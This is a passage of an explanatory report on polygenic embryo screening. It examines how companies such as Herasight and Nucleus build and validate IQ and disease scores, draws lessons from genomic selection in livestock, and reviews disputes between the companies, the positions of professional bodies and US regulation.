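These results are good evidence that the score predicts more than skill at one quiz. In support of the UK Biobank estimate, Fawns-Ritchie and Deary found a correlation of 0.83 between general ability measured with the biobank's full set of tests and with standard tests. But Williams, Labouret and colleagues (2022), one of whom later joined Herasight, wrote that UK Biobank lacks a high-quality measure of intelligence. The general factor they extracted from eight of its tests explained only 29 percent of the variance in results,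 compared with about 40 percent for a typical broad set of tests.

The American data are more independent because Herasight did not use them to train the score. But the sample is small, and the 95 percent interval for the last row is about 0.33 to 0.54, or 5.4 to 8.8 points.

Herasight also ran simulations in which the correction recovered the true effect. This shows that the arithmetic works, but the company made the simulated errors random, so it could not test whether errors in real data are random.

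Gusev compares a 6-point IQ gain with the 8-point average difference between a person's results on two tests taken 30 days apart. This comparison makes the gain look less important than it is, because random differences between sittings average out over time, while a difference in ability lasts.

### Choosing the most heritable version of each test

Herasight's developers created many alternative measures from UK Biobank's results for each of 11 cognitive tasks. They weighted some questions more than others, rescaled the results or adjusted for different background factors. They then ran a quick GWAS on each version and kept the one with the highest genetic signal relative to noise.

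This can produce a better label. For example, a question that nearly everyone answers correctly provides little information about ability, so giving it less weight reduces noise. With a less noisy label, a GWAS can detect more variants from the same number of people.

However, a strong genetic signal can come from something other than ability. Suppose one version of a vocabulary test gives extra weight to words that people learn in wealthy homes. Genetic variants that are more common in wealthy families would be associated with the results, and the test would look more heritable. The version that looks most heritable could be the one that best captures family background. The developers want a better measure of ability but are choosing labels by their genetic signal, so selection on a proxy can go wrong before any embryo exists.

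Herasight guards against this by excluding all UK Biobank siblings from the process and then testing the finished score on them. The test compares the score with the siblings' actual results on the 13 questions, not with a version of those results chosen for its heritability. A score that mainly tracked family wealth would lose most of its strength among siblings, but Herasight's keeps 88 percent, which suggests that the label does not mainly reflect family background.

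The comparison would not reveal a shift toward some other inherited trait that improves test results, such as speed or willingness to guess, because siblings differ in those traits too. The American tests are a partial check, since they require different skills.

### Filling in missing scores

Many people in UK Biobank skipped some or all of the cognitive tests. Herasight estimated the missing scores with an autoencoder, a neural network that converts a person's data into an internal code and then reconstructs the data from it. Its inputs included demographic, social, economic and occupational information.

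An, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning-based phenotype imputation on population-scale biobank data increases genetic discoveries*, explain how such a network learns. During training, their program hides some known values and adjusts the network until it can reconstruct them. It hides them in the patterns in which real data go missing, such as a whole questionnaire at once. When the researchers instead tested the program by hiding single values at random, its apparent accuracy for depression rose from an r² of 0.41 to 0.76, presumably because the person's answers to closely related questions were often still available.

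Imputation can add a lot of data. For strictly defined depression, it increased the effective sample from 67,164 people to 193,379. But a network that predicts intelligence from jobs and incomes will give high scores to people with good jobs and high incomes. A variant that is more common in prosperous families may then appear in the GWAS to raise intelligence. Information about education could also re-enter the label this way, even though Herasight left years of schooling out of its GWAS data.

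Van den Berg and colleagues, who have no stated link to the companies, tested this danger by imputing scores on the same 13-question test with a simpler, linear method. They began with 154 variables correlated with the test results, and the imputed scores had a correlation of 0.52 with real ones. But the genetic influences on the imputed scores overlapped too much with those on height and on the parts of education that have little to do with cognitive ability, which suggested that the method was picking up social background or ancestry. Cutting the list to 82 variables reduced this overlap but lowered the correlation to 0.46.

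Adding the imputed scores to the real ones increased the sample from 283,418 to 455,402 people and the number of associated variants from 390 to 550. Polygenic scores trained on the larger dataset also predicted real test results better in other studies, both among unrelated people and within families. But van den Berg and colleagues concluded that the imputed scores probably contained some noncognitive signal. The genetic correlation between imputed and real scores was 0.74, and it would be 1 if the same genetic influences affected both equally. They warn against treating imputed scores as "interchangeable with direct cognitive measurements".

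*From Foundations to Frontiers* describes research by Miao and colleagues, who found that a GWAS on machine-imputed traits can produce many false positives. They correct for this by estimating each variant's effect on both the imputed and the observed values, then using the difference to adjust the result.

Herasight used its imputed values only to choose among versions of the tests and in supporting studies, and it validated the score on real results. The measured effect of 0.355 is therefore a fair estimate of how well the score predicts the test, however the company filled the gaps in its training data. But we cannot tell from it which other traits the score may have picked up from the imputed data. Herasight has also not published its full method, so outsiders cannot measure how much the imputed values influenced the final weights.

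### When does a lower risk mean a healthier child?

Another weakness of disease labels is that they divide people into two groups even when the illness has no clear boundary. Gusev illustrates this with obesity, counting anyone with a BMI above 40 as a case. In a simulation with ten embryos and a score that explains 9 percent of the variance, choosing the best embryo lowered BMI by only 1 to 2 points but cut the risk of obesity by almost 45 percent.

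Both figures come from the same children. Many of the cases that selection "prevents" are people who have a BMI just under 40 instead of 41. For someone 1.7 meters tall, the difference is about 3 kilograms. The person no longer meets the definition of severe obesity but has nearly all the same health problems.

The 45 percent also leaves out some benefits. A child who would have had a BMI of 36 and instead has 35 is slightly better off, although no diagnosis changes. For a condition like this, parents would learn more from the expected change in BMI than from the reduction in risk.

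Cancer is closer to the liability threshold model described earlier. Cells either become malignant and spread or they don't, so someone kept just below the threshold avoids the disease. The fit is imperfect, as Gusev acknowledges, because some growths are precancerous and some tumors are more aggressive than others. Still, a 45 percent reduction in cancer risk would roughly mean that 45 percent fewer people develop cancer.

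Psychiatric diagnoses are harder to classify. Gusev simulated a condition with a spectrum of severity, in which the top 1 percent of liability counts as a definite case, the next 1 percent as a broader form and the next 3 percent as mild. The simulation estimates what would have happened to a child with the definite form if the parents had chosen a different embryo and the environment had stayed the same. Choosing the best of 10 to 20 embryos cut the risk of the definite form by 60 to 70 percent. But most of the children who avoided it were still in the top 5 percent of liability, and about half of those had the broader form. Almost none were completely unaffected. Selection mainly made the illness less severe, which could still matter a great deal to a family.

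Whether schizophrenia and autism follow this pattern is disputed, and Gusev cites one study of each that suggests they do. In the schizophrenia study, polygenic scores were highest in people with the narrowest diagnosis and fell steadily through the milder ones. This is only moderate evidence, because the threshold model also assumes continuous underlying risk. The autism study is stronger evidence, because it measured how people functioned on both sides of the diagnostic line. Children with the same number of harmful new mutations had similar social and communication difficulties whether or not they had a diagnosis.

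Symptoms can lie on a spectrum and still reach a point where their effects become much more serious. For example, a first psychotic episode that leads to hospital may change a person's life far more than a small increase in unusual thoughts. Companies could help parents judge how serious the effects might be by predicting hospital stays or the ability to live independently, but the usual label records only whether a person has the diagnosis.

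### What no label records

Parents generally want their child to have a good life, and no company trains a score on that. The closest substitutes are the health indexes described earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten, those from Genomic Prediction and Herasight account for longevity and patients' own ratings of their quality of life. The indexes reflect suffering from the diseases they include, but they don't capture differences in well-being among people without those diseases, such as whether they are lonely.

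IQ could serve as a proxy for a good life if a higher IQ also improved other parts of life. Herasight's sibling comparison of life outcomes, described earlier, gives an idea of how much it might. The top-scoring of ten embryos would score about 1.09 standard deviations above the average for the couple's embryos. Herasight's estimates imply that the resulting child would have, on average, 0.17 standard deviations more education, 0.11 more income, 0.11 more satisfaction with friendships and 0.08 better self-reported health.

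Gusev is more skeptical that intelligence improves health, citing a study that used genetic variants as a natural experiment. The study found that intelligence had no effect on cancer or mortality and little effect on most other measures of health, while education did have an effect. The two results do not directly conflict, since Herasight's estimate is small and concerns self-reported health.

Herasight found no significant difference between siblings in general happiness (p = 0.88) or work satisfaction (p = 0.94). The company notes that its sample may have been too small to detect weak effects, and people's ratings of their own happiness are noisy labels too. But earlier research had also found that intelligence has little direct effect on well-being.

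## What has stronger selection on such scores done in farm animals?

Farmers have bred livestock on predicted genetic merit for decades, and American dairy breeders have used scores much like polygenic scores since 2009. Breeders select more strongly than any couple choosing among embryos can, and they repeat it every generation. Livestock therefore provide the best evidence of what happens to other traits when people select strongly for a few.

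### How breeders choose a dairy bull

Bulls give no milk, so breeders used to judge a bull by his daughters, which meant waiting years for them to calve and produce milk. Genomic selection removes this wait because researchers can calculate a polygenic score for a newborn calf, using weights estimated from animals with known records. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports that the American system uses 78,964 markers and combines the score with the traditional evaluation. Wiggans and Carrillo both work for the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, the industry body that runs the system.

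A young calf's score is less accurate than the records of many daughters, but the time saved more than makes up for this:

annual gain = i × ρ × σ / L

- i is how strongly breeders select.
- ρ is the accuracy of the prediction.
- σ is the standard deviation of the genetic influences on the trait.
- L is the generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born.

For bulls, L fell from seven years to less than 2.5 within nine years of the change, according to *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds*. Even if accuracy had fallen by a fifth, selecting bulls would have produced gains 2.2 times as fast as before.

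American breeders rank animals by Net Merit, an index that converts many traits into expected lifetime profit. Among Holstein bulls on the market, average Net Merit rose by $13 a year from 2000 to 2004, $40 a year from 2005 to 2009 and $85 a year after 2011. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* that genomic selection in France raised annual genetic gains by 33 percent in Holsteins and 71 percent in the Normande breed. These are gains in predicted merit, so they depend on the predictions being right.

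### More milk, fewer pregnancies

Much of the increase in milk yield came before genomic selection. The annual yield of American Holsteins rose 79 percent from 1964 to 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms per cow (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019, *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*). By 2004, cows also took about 30 days longer to conceive.

An experiment at the University of Minnesota gives strong evidence that selection for milk yield, rather than changes in farming, caused the decline in fertility. The university had kept a group of Holsteins unselected since 1964, in the same conditions as a group selected for milk. Yield and fertility stayed level in the unselected cows, while in the selected cows yield rose and fertility fell, as they did nationally. Norman, Guinan and colleagues report in *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs*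 that the time from calving to the next conception grew by 37 days between 1960 and 2000, and attribute about 75 percent of the increase to selection for yield.

Other experiments found effects of different sizes. The table shows three of them, taken from *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998), a review of more than 100 studies.

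| Experiment | Cows | Milk per lactation, selected and unselected | Days from calving to conception, selected and unselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein, 20 years | 20 | 10,814 and 6,912 kg | 217 and 74 |
| Jersey, 17 years | 1,056 | 6,594 and 5,528 kg | 110 and 99 |
| Holstein, 16 years | 625 | 9,100 and 6,883 kg | No significant difference in trend |

The most dramatic result comes from only 20 cows, but it suggests how the side effect might work. After calving, a high-yielding cow usually cannot eat enough to replace the energy in its milk, so it uses up body reserves, which may disrupt the hormones that control reproduction. In the experiment, both groups ovulated again after about a month, but the selected cows took 66 days to show signs of heat, compared with 43 for the others.

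The relationship between milk yield and fertility may also have changed as selection continued. Studies using data from before 1970 found little or no association, while later studies more often found that high-yielding cows were less fertile. Changes in herd management may explain part of this, but Rauw and colleagues point out that selection changes how common each variant is, and genetic correlations depend on those frequencies. A correlation measured before selection begins may therefore be a poor guide to side effects many generations later.

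Ma and colleagues found that about 40 percent of markers in the Holsteins' DNA had changed in frequency by at least 10 percentage points since 1964. One version of a marker in a gene linked to male infertility had fallen from 99 to 39 percent. The first 20 years of selection changed far more markers than the next 20. This is consistent with geneticists evaluating only a few traits before 1985, because selecting on more traits spreads the pressure over more of the genome.

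### Leg and heart problems in broiler chickens

Dutch broilers, chickens raised for meat, gained about 21 grams a day in 1965 and 45 grams in 1996. Rauw and colleagues describe an experiment that compared a commercial strain from 1991 with a line that had bred at random since 1957. By 42 days of age, 9.7 percent of the commercial birds had died, compared with 2.2 percent of the random-bred birds. A defect of the growing leg bone affected 47.5 percent of the commercial birds and 1.2 percent of the random-bred birds. The two strains came from different original populations, so selection may not account for the whole difference.

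Fast-growing chickens need more oxygen, but their hearts and lungs are smaller relative to their bodies. This may explain why more of them develop heart failure and ascites, a buildup of fluid in the abdomen. Ascites was once a disease of high altitudes, where oxygen is scarce, but since about 1980 farmers have seen it even at sea level.

Selection for growth also seems to weaken resistance to infection. In one natural outbreak of a bacterial disease, 11.8 percent of turkeys from a line selected for weight died, compared with 1.6 percent of unselected turkeys. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* cites a meta-analysis that found selection for growth had a large negative effect on immune function in poultry.

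Breeders sometimes keep selecting for a trait despite its side effects. Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured hens during mating, so breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination and continued to select for weight.

### Hens that harm their cage mates

An animal's genes can also affect the animals around it. Laying hens sometimes peck one another to death, and a hen that does so may lay plenty of eggs herself. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, express a hen's total genetic value as:

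total value = A_D + (n − 1) × A_S

A_D is the effect of a hen's genes on her own output, A_S is their effect on each cage mate's output, and n is the number of hens in the cage. Suppose that in a cage of four, one hen's genes add 10 eggs a year to her own output but reduce each cage mate's by 5. Her total value is 10 − (3 × 5) = −5 eggs a year. A breeder who selects the best individual layers would keep her, but one who selects the best cages would tend not to.

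William Muir selected hens by the performance of their group, and mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 percent within a few generations. He compared them with unselected hens, so the experiment doesn't show that selecting individual hens makes groups worse, though it is sometimes cited as proof of that. Muir's work with quail provides better evidence on that point. When researchers selected individual birds for weight in groups of 16 unrelated quail, weight declined slightly instead of rising.

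A human GWAS also misses effects on other people, because it links a person's variants to that person's own outcomes. If a variant helped people win places at selective universities that would otherwise have gone to someone else, an education score would include their full gain without subtracting the loss to others.

### How dairy breeders repaired the index

The American dairy index focused on production until 1994, according to Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*, an article by a geneticist at the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding. That year the index added udder health and productive life, which measures how long cows stay in the herd. Infertile cows tend to leave early, so selecting for productive life also helped fertility. In 2003 the index added daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that become pregnant in each 21-day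 cycle.

By then, fertility had been falling for about 40 years. Farms had recorded the necessary data for much of that time, but VanRaden, a government geneticist, explained in 2004 that nobody routinely used them for genetic evaluations because fertility has low heritability. The latest estimate is 2.9 percent, according to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026). One cow's record is therefore weak evidence about her genes, but averaging the records of each bull's many daughters can still identify the better bulls. Genomic scores made fertility predictions about 50 percent more reliable than predictions from the parents alone, according to UW–Madison Extension's *Cow fertility in the post genomic era*.

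Holsteins have since become easier to breed. Norman and colleagues found that the average number of inseminations per pregnancy fell from 2.5 in 2010 to 2.0 in 2020, and the success rate of first inseminations rose from 32 to 38 percent. Both genetics and better management contributed.

It is harder to tell how much was genetic, because the fertility measure had a flaw. Its formula assumed that every farm waits 50 days after calving before trying to breed a cow again, so if a farm waited longer, its cows looked less fertile. As farming practices changed, the model attributed some of the effects of these changes to genes, and the genetic trend looked flat or falling while farmers saw fertility improve. The flaw lasted 23 years, even though the system adds data from nearly four million cows each year. The council corrected it in August 2026 after a two-year review, described in *Reintroducing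 Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026), and the estimated trend now rises.

Three things made the repair possible, and embryo selection lacks all of them:

- **Measured outcomes.** Breeders can check predictions against the fertility of a bull's daughters, and Minnesota's unselected cows helped show what had caused the decline. No one yet has adult health records for people selected as embryos.
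- **Short generations.** The council now includes a cow's fertility records 36 months after its birth. A child's risk of dementia may take 80 years to check.
- **A shared index.** Many breeders use Net Merit, so a change in its weights can shift selection across a whole breed. Couples buy different scores from different companies and weigh them as they like.

Dairy farmers also had a financial reason to act, since infertile cows cost them money. Net Merit weights traits by their economic value, so it would give little weight to a problem that hurt cows without reducing profits. Faster selection has also increased inbreeding. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that average inbreeding in North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016, on a scale from 0 to 1.

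### Why one choice among embryos is much weaker

Parents who choose among five embryos get a child they could have had without selection. In the earlier worked example, selection raised the chosen trait by 0.18 standard deviations and the risk of a genetically correlated disease from 1.0 to 1.13 percent. If every couple in a population selected embryos this way for ten generations, and each round worked equally well, the trait would rise by 1.8 standard deviations and the disease risk would reach about 3 percent.

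The effects of embryo selection do not accumulate like this today, because so few people use it. A selected child will probably have children with someone whose parents did not select. On average, the grandchildren would then inherit half the gain and half the side effect, and the next generation a quarter of each.

Breeders mostly selected animals to produce more, which strained the animals' metabolism, whereas parents who select against disease are selecting on traits whose genetic correlations are mostly neutral or favorable. Selection for height or IQ is closer to what breeders did, though far weaker.

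### Eggs from ordinary cells

Couples could select more strongly if they had more embryos. Egg retrieval is the main limit, and in vitro gametogenesis would remove it by growing eggs or sperm from ordinary cells such as skin or blood. The table shows the expected gain in IQ points if all the embryos could lead to a birth.

| Embryos | Gain if R² is 10% | Gain if R² is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
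| 100 | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 15.4 |

A hundred times as many embryos would only about double the gain and any side effects.

In 2016, researchers turned mouse skin cells into eggs that produced healthy, fertile pups. In June 2026, the company Conception announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* that it had turned human blood cells into stem cells, then grown those into miniature ovaries containing early egg cells. It has not yet grown the early egg cells into mature eggs, and it has a commercial interest in presenting the result as a milestone.

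Research on making sperm from stem cells is at a similar stage. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania combined human stem cells with cells from developing mouse testes and transplanted them into live mice. According to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, some cells began the specialised division that produces sperm, but none matured fully. The title of a November commentary by Delange (2026), *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, suggests that some companies are commercialising the technique before the evidence supports it.

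Another method has produced human eggs that can be fertilized by putting the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor egg, the technique that created Dolly the sheep. Vazquez (2026), in *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel*, calls the work preliminary. The method might help women who have no working eggs, but each new egg requires a donor egg, so it would not supply hundreds of embryos.

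### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Repeated selection could have much larger effects. A laboratory would score a set of embryos, take stem cells from the best, grow those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos for the next round. Ten generations of selection could pass before any child was born. This isn't possible in 2026 because laboratories can't yet grow mature human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

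One couple could not supply enough genetic variety for many rounds of selection. Their embryos are siblings, so crossing them would cause severe inbreeding. The laboratory would have to mix in embryos from other families, so the final child would share less DNA with the couple.

The scores would also become less accurate. Wiggans and Carrillo explain that markers and causal variants separate over the generations, so dairy geneticists need new records to re-estimate the effects. A laboratory selecting human embryos would have no new records, because nobody would grow up between rounds. It would have to use weights estimated from the original adults, and any side effects would go unnoticed until the children were born or much later.

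## Can anyone check the scores before they are used?

A company can show that it reads an embryo's DNA correctly and that its score distinguishes between adult siblings, but nobody can yet show that choosing embryos by the score makes people healthier, because the children are too young. In the meantime, couples depend on indirect tests, and the companies that sell the scores run most of them.

### Two scores, one set of embryos

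Suppose a couple pay two companies to rank the same five embryos by their risk of type 2 diabetes. Herasight says its own score explains 21 percent of the variance in liability and Orchid's about 5 percent. If Orchid's score captures nothing that Herasight's misses, the correlation between the two is √(0.05/0.21) = 0.49. The same embryo would then come first in both rankings only about 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if the scores were unrelated.

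Equally accurate scores can disagree too. Suppose researchers split a large study in half and train one score on each half. If each half contains enough people to reach half of the maximum possible accuracy, the two scores will predict equally well but have a correlation of only about 0.5, because each contains its own errors. For any two embryos, the chance that the scores rank them in opposite orders is:

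chance of disagreement = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

Here ρ is the correlation between the scores, and the angle is in radians. Five embryos make ten pairs, so the table multiplies this chance by ten. The last column shows how much the expected gain would rise if the couple averaged two equally accurate scores instead of using one.

| Correlation between the scores | Pairs in opposite order, out of ten | Extra gain from averaging |
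|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 26% |
| 0.50 | 3.3 | 15% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1% |

Two scores can both be useful even if they pick different embryos. If they are equally accurate, they bring the same expected gain over many couples. But a couple who see only one ranking can't tell which parts of it another score would reverse.

A company could show how uncertain its ranking of embryos is without buying a competitor's score. LDpred2, for example, estimates a score's weights by passing through the genome many times and averaging the results. The company could instead keep the weights from each pass, score the embryos with every set and report how often each embryo came first. An embryo that came first in 90 percent of passes would be a much safer choice than one that came first in 30 percent.

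Even exact weights would leave most of the outcome uncertain. Turley and colleagues gave an interval of −3.2 to +4.2 years for education. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, this implies that the chosen child has about a 40 percent chance of getting less schooling than a randomly chosen sibling would have. The researchers warn that people tend to neglect this variation and that some customers may expect a guarantee.

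### Errors in reading the embryo

Researchers usually validate scores on adults, whose blood or saliva supplies plenty of DNA. When a laboratory copies DNA from the few cells taken from an embryo, it can lose one of the two parental versions at a given position. An embryo with one copy of a variant then appears to have none or two.

Such errors largely cancel out in a score that adds up hundreds of thousands of variants, but they reduce accuracy more among siblings than among unrelated embryos. Suppose a laboratory's scores correlate at 0.95 with the true scores among unrelated embryos. Siblings' true scores have half the variance, while the errors are just as large, so the correlation among siblings is 0.91. The couple therefore lose about 9 percent of the expected gain instead of 5 percent.

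Misreading one position matters more when a single variant has a large effect, as APOE ε4 does on Alzheimer's disease. Ishii (2026) notes in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that comparing each embryo with both parents may improve the reading. For instance, if an embryo appears to have two copies of APOE ε4 but the father has none, the laboratory knows that something went wrong.

Ishii also warns that the biopsied cells may not match the cells that become the child, because embryos are often mosaics of genetically different cells. This is probably a bigger problem for chromosome tests than for polygenic scores. All of an embryo's cells descend from one fertilized egg, so they share nearly all their common variants. They differ mostly in whole or partial chromosomes that some cells gained or lost.

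The laboratory's reading of the embryo's DNA is the easiest part of the process to check. Once the child is born, anyone with a sample of the child's DNA can recalculate the score and compare it with the embryo's.

### Why the outcomes will take decades

The first baby from a polygenically selected embryo was born by 2021 and will turn 50 around 2071. Even then, one person's health would be almost no evidence of whether the test works. A randomized trial would need about 1,100 children in each group, followed past the usual age of onset, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in disease risk from 5 to 2.7 percent. The companies have so far helped create dozens of babies, possibly hundreds, and did not assign any of them at random.

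Results for IQ could come sooner. Herasight announced its IQ score in mid-2025, so the first children chosen with it could take a good IQ test at age ten, in about 2036. But parents who can pay $50,000 for screening differ from other parents in many ways that affect test results, so a simple comparison of selected and unselected children would be misleading.

Companies also replace their models much faster than children grow up, so by the time anyone learns how well a score worked, the company will probably have stopped selling it. Nucleus, for example, released its Origin disease models in October 2025 and a new set called Vitruvian, which includes IQ, in September 2026.

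Klausner and colleagues therefore treat the benefits as something researchers have to predict with a model. They call their own calculator's results a crude approximation that holds only under the calculator's assumptions. One assumption is that liability to a disease follows a bell curve. They expect this assumption to fail for breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease, where some common variants have large effects.

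### Can adult siblings stand in for embryos?

Researchers can already check the scores in thousands of families by treating adult siblings as if they had been embryos. They "choose" the sibling with the better score and look up what happened to both, as in the tests described earlier.

Herasight considers its sibling tests sufficient, saying they show that its predictors "work for their intended purpose in embryo screening". Such tests can expose overstated predictions, as Herasight's own did for osteoporosis. Klausner and colleagues, who are outside the companies, suggest that sibling data may soon be the most practical way to estimate what happens when parents select against several diseases at once. Their own model can't estimate this.

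The critics object that nobody can test the predicted health gains by experiment, and Klausner and colleagues list this among the reasons that professional societies oppose the practice. Adult siblings differ from embryos in several ways that matter:

- **Number.** Most sibling tests compare two people, whereas a couple may choose among five or ten embryos. Extending the result to ten relies on the bell curve again.
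- **Survival.** Every sibling in UK Biobank lived to at least 40. The data cannot show what a score does to implantation, miscarriage or childhood disease.
- **Era.** The siblings grew up in the middle of the twentieth century.
- **Knowledge.** Their parents never saw a score.

The companies pay little attention to the last difference. Ishii argues that parents who put too much faith in a score may neglect what the child needs to fulfill the prediction. A child from a "low-risk" embryo might still need help with diet and exercise to avoid diabetes, and one chosen for a high IQ would still need teaching and encouragement. Children may also resent parents who push them toward a predicted trait and refuse to cooperate once they are old enough. Ishii gives no data on how often this happens. Parents might equally respond to a high-risk score by watching the child's health more closely, which would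 make the outcome better than predicted.

Sibling tests are good evidence that a score can rank embryos better than chance, but much weaker evidence for a specific prediction, such as a 9 percent lifetime risk of schizophrenia for a child born in 2027. That risk also depends on conditions that have changed since the siblings were young.

### A calculator based on strangers

Genomic Prediction's public calculator estimates a couple's risk reduction from data on unrelated people, whose scores vary more than siblings' do. Klausner and colleagues argue that this overstates the benefit, citing the sibling study by Widen and colleagues, whose affiliations include Genomic Prediction.

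The earlier example shows the size of the mistake. The disease affects 5 percent of people, and its score explains 10 percent of the variance in liability. The lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 × √0.10 = 0.37 below the mean among strangers and 0.26 below it among siblings. The last row of the table also allows for failed transfers, assuming that each of the five embryos has a 50 percent chance of leading to a birth and that at least one does.

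| What the calculation assumes | Child's risk | Relative reduction | Couples per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated people | 1.9% | 62% | 32 |
| Five siblings, all of whom could be born | 2.7% | 47% | 43 |
| Five siblings, half of transfers succeed | 3.6% | 28% | 70 |

A calculator with both mistakes would more than double the apparent benefit, even if the score were excellent. Testing the score on adults would not reveal this, because the error is in how the company uses scores to calculate the benefit it promises.

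Outsiders found the problem because the calculator was public. They also found gaps in the other companies' calculators. Orchid's, for example, lets couples enter illnesses among some relatives but not in a child they already have, although an affected child can greatly raise the starting risk. Klausner and colleagues have published their own calculator's code, so anyone can check it for mistakes.

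### Herasight against Nucleus

When Herasight launched in 2025, it publicly challenged its competitors' science. According to Astral Codex Ten, it criticized Nucleus most harshly, calling that company's predictions misleading and unreliable. Herasight's best-documented example was the 12-variant ADHD score described earlier. It could test that score because it knew which variants Nucleus had used.

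The dispute spread in November 2025, when Nucleus put more than 1,000 advertisements in the New York subway. TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics subway ad blitz triggers fraud allegations and a competitor lawsuit* (2025) reports that critics accused the company of using AI-generated customer testimonials and plagiarizing white papers, and that its founder, Kian Sadeghi, responded with accusations against competitors instead of addressing theirs. These are allegations, and some of the most vocal critics sell their own tests.

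The month before, Sadeghi had told Axios that Nucleus's Origin disease models are "open weighted", meaning that any researcher can obtain and build on them. An academic group with its own sibling data could therefore test all nine models without relying on Nucleus's word. Nucleus staff and others also released a sibling test of nine scores that month. These steps make the newer disease scores easier to check, though they don't resolve the problems with the old ADHD score.

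The people who run these tests often have ties to more than one seller. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* lists both Sadeghi and Nathan Treff as authors. Treff was also first author of the 2020 sibling test of Genomic Prediction's health index.

Competitors have exposed some real errors, since they have both the expertise and the motive to find them. But they also have a motive to publish only the errors that hurt others. Herasight's cognitive score has not faced an equally detailed test because the company has kept secret how the score is calculated.

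### A published score with a secret recipe

The journal that published Herasight's cognitive score in 2026 explained its decision to publish in an editor's note. All three reviewers had asked for the full algorithm, and the handling editor encouraged the authors to supply it. The authors made the other changes but withheld the algorithm as proprietary. Two reviewers accepted this, and the third strongly recommended rejection.

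The editors found that other publishers' policies usually leave the matter to the editor, and they accepted the paper. They acknowledged that nobody can independently verify how much of the variance the score explains. They also disclosed that one of the journal's associate editors consults for the company, and said that this editor had no part in handling the paper.

Herasight argues in its defense that the paper's main contribution is its tests, not the score. The tests compare siblings and correct for unreliable measurement, and any researcher with access to the same data can repeat them on another score. The authors repeated them on a score built from published GWAS results and say that it supports the same conclusions. They add that the scoring weights underlie a product the company is still developing.

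This is a reasonable defense of the paper's general claims. If a public score also keeps most of its predictive power among siblings, other researchers can confirm that finding without Herasight's help. But customers buy Herasight's own score, and the size of its effect determines how many IQ points they can expect. They have to trust that the company calculated that effect correctly and that no information about the test siblings leaked into the training.

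Herasight could allow a check without revealing its weights. An outside group could send it the genomes of siblings whose test results only the group knows, receive the scores and calculate the effect itself. This would show whether the advertised effect is real, but not how the score works or what else it might reflect.

### What professional bodies say

No major professional body in the field has endorsed polygenic embryo screening. The European Society of Human Genetics called it "an unproven, unethical practice" in the title of its 2022 statement. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, which represents fertility specialists, does not support clinical use, according to Ishii. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics published a statement in 2024. According to Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics*, a company profile that reprints news stories, the college thinks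 the practice has moved too fast with too little evidence.

ASRM, the American fertility doctors' society, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Ishii suggests that ASRM's support for single-gene testing for adult-onset diseases could also justify polygenic screening for late-onset diseases. ASRM's committee did not draw that conclusion when it considered polygenic screening directly.

Better sibling data or more accurate scores could answer the objection that embryo selection is unproven, but not the ethical objections that parents will come to treat children as products or that people with unwanted traits will face more stigma. Ishii expects more accurate tests to worsen the problem of treating children as products, because more parents would use the tests. Klausner and colleagues list more practical harms among the objections, including discarded embryos, poor counseling, too many choices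 and going through IVF only to get the scores.

Supporters reply that parents should be free to decide what the information is worth. Schleede, a provider quoted in an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026), says the customers are people who are "risk averse and don't want to simply roll the dice". The argument for parental choice is strongest for couples who already need IVF. They have to choose which embryo to transfer first, and choosing at random or by appearance has no better record of preventing diabetes. If the score is even slightly informative and the couple understand its limits, looking at it seems unlikely to make their choice worse. The argument is weaker for a fertile couple who would go through egg retrievals and spend tens of thousands of dollars for a benefit that nobody has observed.

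In nationally representative surveys of Americans that Ishii cites, most respondents approved of using the scores to select against conditions such as cancer and heart disease, and about half accepted their use for intelligence. Respondents' most common concern was that parents would form false expectations of the child.

### What American law requires

No federal rule prevents an American company from selling polygenic embryo scores, according to a September 2026 article reprinted by Simplify, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve them as it approves drugs. Federal standards for clinical laboratories mainly cover how accurately a laboratory measures DNA, not whether a score predicts health. In 2024 the FDA adopted a rule that would have brought tests developed by individual laboratories under its review, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

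States can be stricter. New York runs its own approval program for such tests, and TBPN Digest reports that Nucleus could not offer its services in the state while it was advertising in the subway.

Federal advertising law applies nationwide. Turley and colleagues explain that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, including omissions that would mislead a customer. In 2021 they urged the FTC to define what evidence a company needs before advertising an expected gain. The agency had already intervened in the 1990s and 2000s, when fertility clinics were advertising misleading pregnancy rates.

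On September 11, 2026, the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change its advertising. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that NAD found the company had overstated how accurately it predicts disease risk, height, IQ and eye color. NAD's recommendations are not legally binding, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

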